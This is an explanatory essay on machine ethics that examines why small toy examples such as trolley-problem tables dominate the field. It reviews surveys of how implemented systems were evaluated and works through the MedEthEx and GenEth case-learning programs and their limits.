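# Toy examples in machine ethics: why small prototypes dominate the field and what they can show

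## What is machine ethics, and what makes an example a toy?

Machine ethics is research on building machines whose decisions take moral considerations into account. A typical question is whether a robot in a care home should keep reminding a resident who refuses to take a pill. The resident's health is a reason to give another reminder and respect for their autonomy is a reason not to, so someone has to work out how a machine should weigh the two. The older field of computer ethics deals with people's conduct in areas such as hacking, software ownership and privacy. Anderson and Anderson make the same distinction between ethics for machines and ethics for the people who use them in *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 collection of the field's early essays. Other authors use "machine morality", "artificial morality" or "computational ethics" to mean much the same thing as machine ethics.

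The term "machine ethics" is older than the field. In *A Question of Responsibility*, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop (1987) called for a theory and practice of machine ethics, but little followed for some years. At a workshop in Florida in May 1991, the computer scientist Gips (1991) presented *Towards the Ethical Robot*, which went through the main ethical theories and considered what a programmer would need to implement each. He had heard of one existing system, which two other speakers presented at the same meeting. Peter Danielson's book on virtuous robots for virtual games came out in 1992. AAAI, the main American association for AI research, held its first symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, on 4–6 November 2005, chaired by Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen. AAAI (2005) lists nineteen papers. Wallach (2007), who co-authored one of them, wrote that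 most of the talks were philosophical or legal; he counted three that dealt with implementations and called those "pretty primitive". The magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed with a special issue in July/August 2006. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines*, Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) recount that the organizers wanted to give evidence that ethics is computable and that ethical principles can guide an autonomous system. They deliberately kept their scope modest at first because most people then took the subject for science fiction.

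### Kinds of ethical machine

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, distinguishes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. Qatar's robotic camel jockeys are an example, because they reduce the need for slave boys to ride. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does.

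Moor recommended that the field aim for explicit agents, because he thought full agents were too ambitious a goal and implicit ones too modest. Most researchers in machine ethics have shared that goal. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys only systems with an explicit sensitivity to ethical variables, so it cannot show how common such systems are among ethical machines in general.

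Moor's implicit agents act automatically in fixed situations, while his explicit agents adjust general principles to various kinds of situations. He concedes that the difference may be one of degree. A program with a variable called "harm" that has only ever run on one situation uses the terms of an explicit agent, but has only been shown to act as an implicit agent would.

*Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) sets out three ways to design an explicit agent. In a top-down design, the programmer builds in a moral theory or a set of rules. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a software agent that has a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", and picks the action that violates the ranking least. A bottom-up design learns from cases or feedback. The programmer might supply pairs of actions,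 score each action in whole numbers on features such as harm, benefit or respect for autonomy, and mark the better action in each pair. An algorithm then extracts a rule that fits the pairs. A hybrid design starts with some rules or values and modifies them as it learns. Charisi and colleagues note that top-down methods work best where designers fully understand a problem and can specify it formally. Small examples meet that condition almost automatically because the designers invent the problems themselves.

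### The trolley problem as a table

The best-known of these small examples goes back to a 1967 article on abortion by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In today's usual version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who cannot escape. Pulling a lever would divert it to a side track, where it would kill one person. The question is whether someone standing at the lever should pull it.

A logic program or a utility calculator cannot take that story as it stands. Its author has to produce an encoding, a translation of the situation into symbols or numbers. The simplest one looks like this:

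| Option | Who dies | Deaths | Value of each death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the lever | the five | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| Pull the lever | the one | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The author filled in the first four columns. The program filled in the last one, compared −1 with −5, and returned "pull the lever" because −1 is greater. The author decided everything else: that there were two options, that each had one certain outcome, that deaths were the relevant fact (and not, say, who had ignored a warning sign), and that every death had the same value.

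Gips had already listed what a robot would need in order to do the whole job itself. To judge actions by their consequences, it needs a way of describing the situation, a way of generating possible actions, a means of predicting what each action would lead to, and a method of evaluating the result. Only the evaluation is the "ethical" component, in his view, and he did not pretend that the prediction was easy. The evaluation has the general form

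Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is the good or ill that befalls person i and wᵢ is the weight that person receives. In the trolley table every weight is 1, and p is −1 for someone who dies and 0 for someone who lives. Now suppose the person on the side track is the lever-puller's daughter, and the author gives her a higher weight. The program still returns "pull the lever" until her weight reaches 5, where the options tie. Above 5 it returns "leave the lever". The code is the same throughout.

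The choice of facts matters as much as the choice of weights. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (2020) works through the trolley problem under four theories, each of which relies on a different fact about the case. Under utilitarianism the relevant fact is the number of deaths, and the verdict is to switch tracks. Egoism, which here means protecting profit, gives the same verdict because killing people is bad for profit. Divine command theory depends on whether the killing is direct, and Kantian ethics on whether the act treats the lone worker as a mere means. Both are marked "yes" in the program's table, so both theories reject switching. Many Kantians would dispute the second "yes". The five would survive just as well if the side track were empty, so it is hard to see how the worker is a means to anything. The program cannot consider that objection,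 because the author settled the difficult part by entering "yes" in the table.

More elaborate encodings change what the author has to enter, but the author's entries still decide the result. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) encodes the principle of double effect, a rule with roots in Catholic theology for actions that have both good and bad results. The model contains the available actions, their consequences, a number for the value of each consequence, and a relation that records which consequences each action is meant to bring about. An action is permissible only if its intended consequences are not negative in value, it does not use a bad consequence as the means to a good one, and its good consequences outweigh its bad ones. With these extra entries, a program can distinguish the lever case from a famous variant in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a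 bystander off a bridge onto the track. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. The program forbids the push because the author has entered the bystander's death as the cause of the rescue.

### Five ways of being small

The trolley table lists few options, and braking, shouting and telephoning the depot are not among them. Choices outside philosophy seldom come with a list of options. Gips illustrated how long such a list can get with a consistent utilitarian who, on the way into a restaurant, has to consider whether the money would do more good feeding starving children, and who then faces the same sort of question at every other moment of the day.

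Its outcomes are also certain. Suppose instead that pulling the lever at speed derails the trolley with probability d, and that a derailment kills all six people. The expected number of deaths is then 1 + 5d if the lever is pulled and 5 if it is not, so a program that minimizes expected deaths will pull it as long as d is below 0.8. Someone now has to supply a value for d and decide whether minimizing expected deaths is the right way to treat a gamble with other people's lives, a moral question that did not arise in the original table.

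The facts in a toy example are also encoded by hand. According to *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022), formalizing the problem accounts for as much of the field's difficulty as formalizing the moral rule. In its vaccination example, the reasoning changes if a significant part of the population is allergic to the vaccine, but a program can account for the allergy only if the model includes it. HERA, a system that represents actions and their consequences as a causal graph and ethical principles as logical formulae, also depends on hand-encoded facts. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out that a person must build the graph beforehand and that the agent cannot revise it in light of new information. Even the agent with the ranked principles relies on outside sources to identify which of its actions violate which principle.

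The table also covers only one decision. It leaves out anything that might happen afterward, such as a second trolley, a promise to keep, or a loss of trust in the machine. A sequence of twenty yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible courses, a little over a million, which is too many to assign values to by hand.

Finally, the programmer decides which answer counts as correct. Someone implementing utilitarianism expects the program to answer "pull the lever" in the trolley problem and counts that output as a success, while a colleague implementing Kantian ethics would report it as a bug.

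These five properties vary independently. A driving simulator can offer a continuous range of steering angles, uncertain outcomes and thousands of decisions in a row, while its programmer alone decides how bad it is to hit a cyclist. A collection of ten thousand written dilemmas can take its right answers from a large public vote, yet each dilemma may still be small, with two options, stated outcomes and no follow-up decisions. A toy example is a scenario with few options and few facts, simplified by its author and used to show that a design works. It is usually small in most of the five ways, but not necessarily in all of them. Calling an example a toy is not a criticism. *Embedded ethics*, a paper on ethical reasoning in autonomous machines, defends thought experiments as "simple yet useful scenarios", though researchers disagree about whether dilemmas make good tests.

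### What a test can show

Researchers can try out a machine, such as the care-home robot, in several settings, including toy examples. In a toy example, the author describes a single case in which a resident refuses a pill, and gives the robot two options and a number for the harm of a missed dose. In a simulation, a second program plays the resident over days or weeks, so what the robot does on Monday affects what it faces on Tuesday, though the author still invented the resident. A benchmark is a shared set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their systems. In a field trial, researchers observe the robot in a few real care homes for a limited time. Deployment means ordinary use, with no researcher in the building, where mistakes can harm real residents. These categories can overlap, since a benchmark may consist entirely of toy examples and a simulated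 world may be tiny.

The value of a test in any of these settings depends on two kinds of validity. Internal validity is the degree to which a test shows what it claims about the scenario tested. For example, the output "pull the lever" is weak evidence that the trolley program chooses by counting deaths, because a program that always returned the bottom row of the table would give the same output. A careful author would swap the rows, then put the one person on the main track and the five on the side track, and check that the answer changes when it should. With so few entries, an author can often also prove that the program picks the option with the fewest deaths in every table of this form. Few real-world tests can provide such strong evidence. In a field trial, the residents, the staff and the robot's sensors all vary at once, so it may be hard to tell why the robot acted as it did.

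External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the scenario tested, and the trolley table has very little of it. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) asked whether trolley cases might become one of the first frontiers for machine ethics. They noted that driverless trains were already running in several cities and argued that dilemmas of this type would grow more likely as rail networks became more complex. The performance of a program controlling such a train would depend on whether the cameras could count people on a dark track, how long the train took to stop, and whether its designers had included braking among the options. The trolley table includes none of these factors. Allen and colleagues used the term "bounded morality" for what a machine with preset constraints could achieve. Such a machine would behave inoffensively as long as every situation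 it met fell within the constraints its designers had predicted.

Moor proposed treating a robot's competence at making decisions as an empirical question. Researchers would compare its decisions with human judgments about what it should do, or better, assess the justifications it gave, and so gather evidence of its competence in a given area. He expected robots to do well in some situations and badly in others, and thought it very unlikely that any robot would soon be competent across a wide range. On this approach, a claim of generality, meaning a claim that a method works beyond the cases used to demonstrate it, needs evidence from cases that its authors did not write.

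## How much of the field rests on small examples?

None of the main surveys of machine ethics recorded how large the test scenarios were. Measuring this directly would mean going through the papers and counting the options, facts and decisions in each scenario. The surveys did record whether authors tested their systems at all, where the right answers came from, whether a person had to encode the input by hand, and whether different teams used the same tests. Together these results give a fairly good indirect picture, although the surveys drew on many of the same papers and sorted them in different ways.

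### Fifty systems and how their authors checked them

Tolmeijer and colleagues made the most careful count, which covers papers published up to 2018. They searched eight databases for the word "implementation" together with any of seven names for the field, such as "machine ethics" or "artificial morality". They kept 37 of about 700 results, then checked related work and other papers by the same authors. This brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines.

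The survey included papers that implemented a system and papers that only described one in enough detail for someone else to implement, so some of the 48 machines may never have run. It excluded pure theory, theses and whole books. When an author had written several papers about similar systems, the survey kept only the most comprehensive, so a test reported only in another paper could go uncounted. The surveyors sent their classifications to 45 authors. Eighteen replied, and their replies led to changes in six entries across four papers.

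The survey sorts evaluations into four types. A test compares the system's output with an outside standard, which may be laws or the judgments of experts or ordinary people. A proof shows that the system meets a formal specification, either by logical proof or by model checking, which automatically checks that a property holds in every state of a formal model. An informal evaluation consists of going through a few example scenarios, or just reporting that some results look reasonable. "None" means that the surveyors could not find any evaluation.

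The trolley program from the previous section could be evaluated in any of these ways. If its author prints the verdict "pull the lever" and remarks that a utilitarian would expect this, the evaluation is informal. If the author proves that the program always picks the option with the fewest deaths, the evaluation is a proof. If the author asks a hundred people what they would do and compares their answers with the program's, it is a test. A proof is the most rigorous of the three, but it assumes that the specification is correct. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that authors who have proved their system consistent still need to check that it acts as expected in different cases.

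Almost three in four authors proposed a general method, not tied to a domain such as medicine or driving. Over half gave no evaluation or only an informal one. Only 27% of the systems processed their input automatically; for the rest, a person had to prepare each case beforehand. This is the survey's closest measure of the size of the examples, because few people will encode thousands of situations by hand. The surveyors also found no benchmarks, no agreed tasks and few datasets. Authors rarely published their code, so anyone else who wanted to try a system on new cases would usually have had to rebuild it first.

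### General methods without outside tests

Most of the systems were supposed to be general, and about half had no formal evaluation, but these need not be the same systems. If 74% are general and 50% lack a formal evaluation, the overlap could be anywhere from 24% to 50% of the total. The survey includes a table that lists the domain and the type of evaluation for each system. Its authors did not publish a cross-count of the two, but a tally of the rows gives the following result:

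| | Test | Proof | Informal | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General method | 8 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 37 |
| Tied to a domain | 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| All systems | 16 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 50 |

There are 50 rows for 49 papers because one paper presented two programs. One system for self-driving cars had both a test and a proof, and is counted here as a test. The tally differs slightly from the summary in the text of Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey. Exactly half of the systems in the tally fall under "informal" or "none", but Tolmeijer and colleagues report "over half". The tally also has clearly more tests than proofs, while they report about as many of each.

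By this count, 20 of the 37 general methods had an informal evaluation or none, and only eight had a test. Two of those eight used "laws" as their standard. They tested robots programmed to follow one or more of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, so the standard was hardly independent of the design. The other six, about one in six of the general methods, were compared with the judgments of people other than their designers.

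Among the 13 systems built for a particular domain, eight had a test. The sample is small, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. Someone who builds an ethics adviser for engineers can ask experienced engineers whether its advice is good. Someone who builds a method for all moral decisions has no obvious group of experts to ask, and moral philosophers disagree about the theories involved.

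Tolmeijer and colleagues accept that a few examples may be enough when a paper's main purpose is to develop a theory, so not all 14 informal evaluations should count as failed tests. One dilemma can be enough to explain a new logical notation, but showing that a robot can make ethical decisions in a hospital takes much more evidence. The survey's categories do not distinguish these two uses of examples. They also do not record how many cases a test used, so a system in the "test" column may have faced thousands of cases or a handful.

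### The same systems in a second survey

*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also from 2020, includes a smaller table that compares ten prominent implementations, selected without a systematic search. The table lists a user study, meaning an evaluation with people or in a human environment, for three of them and a simulation for five. Two systems have both, and four have neither. The table also marks six of the ten as available to download, but the appendix gives web addresses for only four of those six.

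At least seven of the ten also appear in the larger survey, which makes it possible to see how two sets of surveyors classified the same work:

| System | Type of evaluation in the larger survey | User study or simulation in the smaller one |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot that follows Asimov's laws | Test | Simulation |
| Robot that mediates between patients and carers | Test | User study |
| HERA | None | Both |
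| Planner for an unmanned aircraft | Proof | Neither |
| Agent that selects its own values | Proof | Neither |
| Agents that judge one another's behavior | Informal | Neither |
| Reinforcement learner that faces two dilemmas | Informal | Simulation |

The surveyors disagree most about HERA, the causal-graph system. One survey lists no evaluation of it, and the other lists both a user study and a simulation. The surveyors may have read different papers about HERA or had different criteria for a user study. Some other differences come from the questions the surveyors asked. The designers of the aircraft planner, for example, verified it by model checking, which is neither a user study nor a simulation, so an entry of "neither" does not mean that nobody checked the system.

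The reinforcement learner was tested on two short dilemmas, one of which was a choice between baking a cake and killing someone. That test could fairly be called either "informal" or a "simulation", so counting simulations doesn't reliably show how many researchers had moved on to something larger. The term "simulation" also covers experiments with physical machines, such as the Asimov experiment, in which a second robot played the human.

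### What changed by 2025

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, surveyed the field again and found a similar pattern. Nearly half of the top-down papers they examined had no evaluation, while most of the bottom-up papers had one. Zhong and colleagues do not count talking the reader through a scenario as an evaluation, so their "no evaluation" category covers much of what the earlier survey called "informal". In the earlier survey's table, 15 of 30 top-down systems had either an informal evaluation or none, which is almost the same share.

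The agreement between the two surveys is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they cover many of the same papers. Zhong and colleagues also call their survey a representative overview, "not intended to be exhaustive", and concentrate on methods for a single agent, so their percentages apply only to the papers they chose. Still, even with newer work in their sample, most approaches remained general and the field had no standard way to evaluate them.

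They suggest that many evaluations are missing because the researchers had not finished implementing their ideas and had nothing to run. When researchers did run experiments, they generally designed the scenarios themselves, and many also set their own criteria for success. They tended to test a system against whatever it was built from, such as a set of rules or people's opinions, so a rule-based program could pass even if its rules were bad.

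The clearest change was in learned systems, whose developers had begun to build on one another's work and to use shared datasets such as ETHICS, a large collection of written situations with moral judgments attached. Resources for other kinds of system also existed by then, including a public repository of dilemmas and a simulated electricity grid in which agents have to share energy fairly. According to Zhong and colleagues, many of the new resources had yet to become popular. Part of the reason may be that each team with a logic-based program would have to encode the shared scenarios by hand, and two teams might encode the same scenario differently.

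### Small worlds in reinforcement learning

Of all the surveys, the one that comes closest to recording size covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and got 605 results. They give the number of papers they kept as 62 in one place and 48 in another. Their review is useful here because it sorts papers by the kind of example the authors used:

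| Kind of example | Papers |
|---|---|
| Sharing resources fairly among agents | 7 |
| Abstract examples with forbidden or preferred states | 6 |
| Moving through an environment with conflicting goals or values | 10 |
| Sophisticated simulations | 2 |
| Other | 10 |

One paper appears under two headings, so the table covers 34 papers. The two sophisticated simulations model an electricity grid and a financial market, though the reviewers call even these only "moderately sophisticated" in their text. Many of the abstract examples are grid worlds, in which an agent moves between squares on a small board and some squares are off limits.

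The share of larger examples is probably higher than two in 34, because the headings do not sort the examples strictly by size. The resource-sharing group ranges from foraging games on a grid to a model of water distribution among several communities. "Other" includes MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark made from text-based games, which is much larger than a grid world. Even so, most of the settings the reviewers describe are small games.

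Different teams seldom used the same setting. Four of the papers share a game in which agents have to deal with rubbish in their path without throwing it at one another, but all four come from one team. Because there were no common tests, researchers generally compared their ethical agent with one that had no ethical component. Such a comparison can show that the component has an effect, but not that one ethical method works better than another.

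Vishwanath and colleagues also doubted that some of the examples were about ethics. One paper in the review concerns a robot chef that learns to cook meals its owner will like, which is a matter of personal preference. Many of the examples with forbidden squares could illustrate ordinary safety constraints equally well. The reviewers warned against "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods built around their developers' moral sensitivities and judgments.

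Two of the three reviewers, Vishwanath and Slavkovik, returned to the subject in 2025 in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*. They describe the work on the rubbish game as "on a small scale based on toy problems". They group it with two other projects, one of them co-written by Vishwanath, and say that all three were a good starting point but did not investigate large-scale, real-world problems. They count MACHIAVELLI and some work with language models as larger-scale exceptions.

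### Counts of language-model tests

Language models already exist, so researchers mostly want to know how well they handle moral matters. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. They concluded that the evaluations focus primarily on whether a model matches human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, a 2026 paper that proposes tests based on fiction, reports, citing the survey, that the "vast majority" of these papers use prepackaged scenarios.

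In a prepackaged scenario, the author has already picked out the morally relevant facts and left out most of the rest. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of an "overwhelming majority" of ethical evaluations. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent second count. Kilov and colleagues add that the scenarios often come from classic thought experiments or psychological questionnaires, and that few studies check whether a model can recognize when it needs more information before it judges.

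A language model can read a situation in plain English, so researchers can easily run thousands of cases without encoding each one first. But in a prepackaged scenario, a person has still chosen which facts the model will see, and Kilov and colleagues regard that choice as much of the model's task.

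## What have programs that learn from a few moral cases shown?

In the surveys, systems that learn from examples have a better record of evaluation than systems with built-in rules. Some of the best-known learning systems used so few examples that anyone can check by hand what they learned and where it stops working.

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that gives advice on one type of dilemma in medical ethics. The team had started with a utilitarian calculator called Jeremy. Its user estimated how pleasant each action would be for each person, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that result was. For each action, the program multiplied each person's two numbers and added up the products. The team moved on from Jeremy because most ethicists think utilitarianism allows people to violate someone's rights whenever doing so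 gives a higher total.

Anderson and colleagues turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven prima facie duties, among them keeping promises and avoiding harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a weightier duty overrides it in a particular case. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is weightier, and Anderson and colleagues worried that people could use this freedom to justify doing whatever they liked. The researchers wanted a program to extract a decision procedure from cases on which ethicists already agree.

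### The eighteen cases of MedEthEx

MedEthEx handles a dilemma in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended. The professional can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy. These three come from a standard set of four principles of medical ethics, which METHAD, a later clinical adviser, also uses. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation and is reasonably free of outside pressure and of internal obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

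Each action gets a score from −2 to 2 on each duty. If going without the treatment would probably cause severe harm, trying again scores 2 on nonmaleficence and accepting the refusal scores −2. For some harm the scores are 1 and −1, and for no harm both are 0, so nonmaleficence has three levels. Beneficence has three levels in the same way, depending on how much the treatment would improve the patient's life. Autonomy has two, because trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores 2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and 1 if it is not. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

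The team trained the program on four of these cases. In the first, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The doctor should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous. The second patient refuses a drug because he has heard false rumors that it is unsafe. The doctor should accept this refusal too, because the drug would only ease the symptoms of a virus that has to run its course. The third has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. The fourth has a large noncancerous growth on his face and refuses simple surgery, apparently out of depression. The doctor should try again to persuade the last two patients.

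From these cases MedEthEx learned that a health worker should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or cost the patient a large benefit. For the nine cases with a fully autonomous refusal, the answer is always to accept. The other nine come out as follows:

| | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Large benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | Accept | Accept (second training case) | Try again (fourth training case) |
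| Some harm | Try again | Try again (third training case) | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

A principle "covers" a case if it ranks the right action above the other one. This principle covers all 18 cases, including the 14 not used in training, which Anderson and colleagues took as support for their approach. The right answers came from a book on surrogate decision-making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team believed reflected a general consensus. Nobody outside the project judged the 14 cases separately.

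The four training cases already imply the answers to 12 of the 14 unseen cases, if we assume that more harm or more lost benefit never weakens the reasons for trying again, and that a more autonomous refusal never strengthens them. In the antibiotic case, the refusal is fully autonomous and the answer is to accept it, despite severe harm and a large lost benefit. The other eight fully autonomous refusals must then have the same answer. Among the refusals that are not fully autonomous, the rumor case settles the one with nothing at stake, and the chemotherapy case settles three more in which at least as much is at stake. The learned principle went beyond what the training cases implied only in the remaining two, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent some or severe harm but bring no other benefit.

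Wallach called the program "quite a lovely, little logical system" that works in "a very confined ethical universe". Anyone can list every case in that universe and check every answer, so the program's internal validity is excellent. Anderson and colleagues were also fairly careful, claiming that a program can work out how to settle conflicts between prima facie duties "at least in a constrained domain".

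### How inductive logic programming finds a principle

MedEthEx learned by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that takes positive and negative examples of a relation and looks for logical clauses that fit every positive example and no negative one. The relation is "action 1 is ethically preferable to action 2", and each example is the difference between the two actions' scores. In the antibiotic case, the scores on nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are (−2, −2, 2) for accepting and (2, 2, −1) for trying again, a difference of (−4, −4, 3). Swapping the actions gives (4, 4, −3), which the program uses as a negative example.

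A clause sets a minimum for each difference. The program starts with minimums so low that every example passes, then raises them until the negative examples fail. If a positive example fails as well, the program adds another clause for it. An action is preferable if it satisfies at least one clause. MedEthEx ended up with four, in which n, b and a are the differences in nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy:

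- a ≥ 3
- n ≥ −1, b ≥ −3 and a ≥ −1
- n ≥ 1 and a ≥ −2
- b ≥ 3 and a ≥ −2

A simpler program would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores, but Anderson and colleagues rejected that method because fixed weights cannot express how these duties relate. The training cases alone show why. If the weights for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy are N, B and A, all positive, then accepting wins in the antibiotic case only if 3A is greater than 4(N + B). Trying again wins in the chemotherapy case only if N + B is greater than A. Together these conditions would make 3A greater than 4A, which is impossible.

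However, the result depends on the scale. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 6 on autonomy instead of 2, weights of 1.1, 0.6 and 1 would reproduce all 18 answers. Clauses are therefore needed partly because of the ethics of the dilemma and partly because the team chose a scale that stops at 2. The team had other reasons for using clauses, including that people can read them and that the method needs few examples.

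Each difference can run from −4 to 4, so the notation allows 9³ = 729 profiles. The dilemma uses 18 of them, or 36 counting mirror images. In all 18, harm and benefit either favor the same option or are not at stake. When they favor different options, the clauses can give contradictory answers. For example, a patient might refuse, out of a confused fear, an operation that would prevent some harm but leave them with a much poorer quality of life. Trying again minus accepting is then (2, −4, −2), which satisfies the third clause, so trying again is preferable. Accepting minus trying again is (−2, 4, 2), which satisfies the fourth, so accepting is also preferable.

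Anderson and colleagues planned to test whether the principle worked in other dilemmas with the same three duties, and whether the method worked with more duties and in other fields. They also noted that a new case can force a change in the principle. How good the learned principle is therefore depends on someone thinking of the right cases.

### GenEth and its six driving cases

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) is a more general version of the method. It starts with no duties or scales. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions, enters cases one at a time, names the ethically relevant features of each, and marks the better action. The program infers duties to maximize or minimize each feature from these entries. If two cases have identical feature values but different right answers, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a missing feature or widen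 a scale. The Andersons used it in four domains, and later for an eldercare robot.

Their worked example concerns assisted driving. A driver is speeding, drifting out of the lane or about to hit something, and the question is whether the car's automated control should take over. An action is a tuple, or ordered list, of five scores, which stand for avoiding a collision, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm to people. A case is the better action's tuple minus the other's. Anderson and Anderson give six:

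| Situation | Better action | Difference (collision, lane, autonomy, speed, harm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver speeds to get a passenger to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
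| 4. The driver, alone, brakes for a bale of hay with a vehicle close behind | Take control | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. The driver goes far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver has not braked for a person in front of the car | Take control | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

In the second case, for example, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0). Taking control therefore scores two points higher on lane-keeping and two points lower on autonomy.

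After the first case, the principle required only that the difference in autonomy be at least −1. Under that principle, the car would never take control from the driver. To fit the second case, the program had to add a clause about the lane. The third case introduced speed and harm as features but did not change the principle. The fourth widened the scales for collisions and harm, and the program now needed three clauses. One accepted an action if its differences were at least −1 for the lane, −1 for autonomy and −3 for harm.

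This four-case principle gives a terrible answer to the sixth case. With a person in front of the car and a driver who isn't braking, leaving the driver in control has a difference of 2 in autonomy and −2 in harm. That satisfies the clause, while taking control satisfies none of the three, so the car would let the driver hit the person. The program corrected this only when the Andersons entered the case. With all six cases, it arrived at a principle of five clauses:

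- lane ≥ 1
- collision ≥ 1
- harm ≥ 1
- speed ≥ 1 and harm ≥ −1
- lane ≥ −1, autonomy ≥ −1, speed ≥ −1 and harm ≥ −1

In Anderson and Anderson's plain-English version of the rule the program found, staying in one's lane is important, drivers should avoid collisions and harm to people, and the car should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. Each clause can be traced back to the cases behind it. People still assigned the scores, though, and some are odd. The harm scores differ by 4 in the bale-of-hay case, where a lone driver risks being hit from behind, but by only 2 where the car is about to hit a person.

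### Trying a seventh case

The six cases and their mirror images cover 12 of 18,225 possible profiles. Scores for collisions, speed and harm run from −2 to 2, so their differences can take 9 values each. Scores for the lane and autonomy run from −1 to 1, so their differences can take 5 values each. The total, 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9, is an upper bound because many of these profiles would never occur on a real road.

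The following example is not one of the Andersons'. A driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and the automated control could hold the car in its lane. Taking control would be better for lane-keeping and much worse for the pedestrian. On the same scales, the scores for taking control minus those for leaving the driver in control are (0, 2, −2, 0, −4). The lane clause requires a difference of at least 1, so the 2 makes taking control preferable. Subtracting the other way gives (0, −2, 2, 0, 4). The harm clause also requires at least 1, so the 4 makes leaving the driver in control preferable as well.

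Each action therefore ranks above the other. This could be read as a tie, since Anderson and Anderson intended a principle to sort actions into ordered groups, with equally good actions in the same group. Hitting the pedestrian would then be as good as missing them, and the program would have no reason to prefer either.

An ethicist could repair this particular failure by adding the example as a seventh training case. The principle should now reject the profile (0, 2, −2, 0, −4), which differs from the weaving driver's profile, (0, 2, −2, 0, 0), only in harm. GenEth would therefore have to add a minimum for harm to the lane clause, which is the correction anyone would want.

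The same failure occurs in other cases. Suppose the driver is about to hit an empty trailer and nobody is in danger. Taking control avoids the collision but reduces the driver's autonomy, for a difference of (2, 0, −2, 0, 0), and satisfies the collision clause. Leaving the driver in control has a difference of (−2, 0, 2, 0, 0) and satisfies the last clause, which has no minimum for collisions. The principle therefore holds in both directions, as it does for 12,995 of all 18,225 profiles, or 71%. The share is also 71% among profiles in which the autonomy scores differ by two points, as they do in all six training cases. Nobody knows how often each profile would come up in driving, so this isn't an error rate, but it does show that the six cases leave most profiles unresolved.

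Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that a principle drawn from "relatively few cases" does not cover every behavior one might expect of an assisted-driving system, or all the ways the behaviors it does cover can interact. They added that more cases would probably refine the principle, and they described its answers to untested cases as provisional. The driving example supports their claim that GenEth can turn agreed cases into a readable rule, but not the idea that a car could use this rule.

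### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate the principles, the Andersons devised an "Ethical Turing Test", modeled on Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. The program passes if enough of its answers match those of an ethicist facing the same dilemmas. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered every question, and their answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances, or 88%.

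Seventeen of the 28 questions, about 60%, were training cases, and GenEth's method guarantees that it reproduces the answers to those. Agreement on them shows that outside ethicists share the verdicts the project gave the program, but it is little evidence that the program can extend those verdicts to new cases. Only the 11 cases held out of training could test that. Two of them were in the driving domain: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and a driver who brakes for a bale of hay with no vehicle behind.

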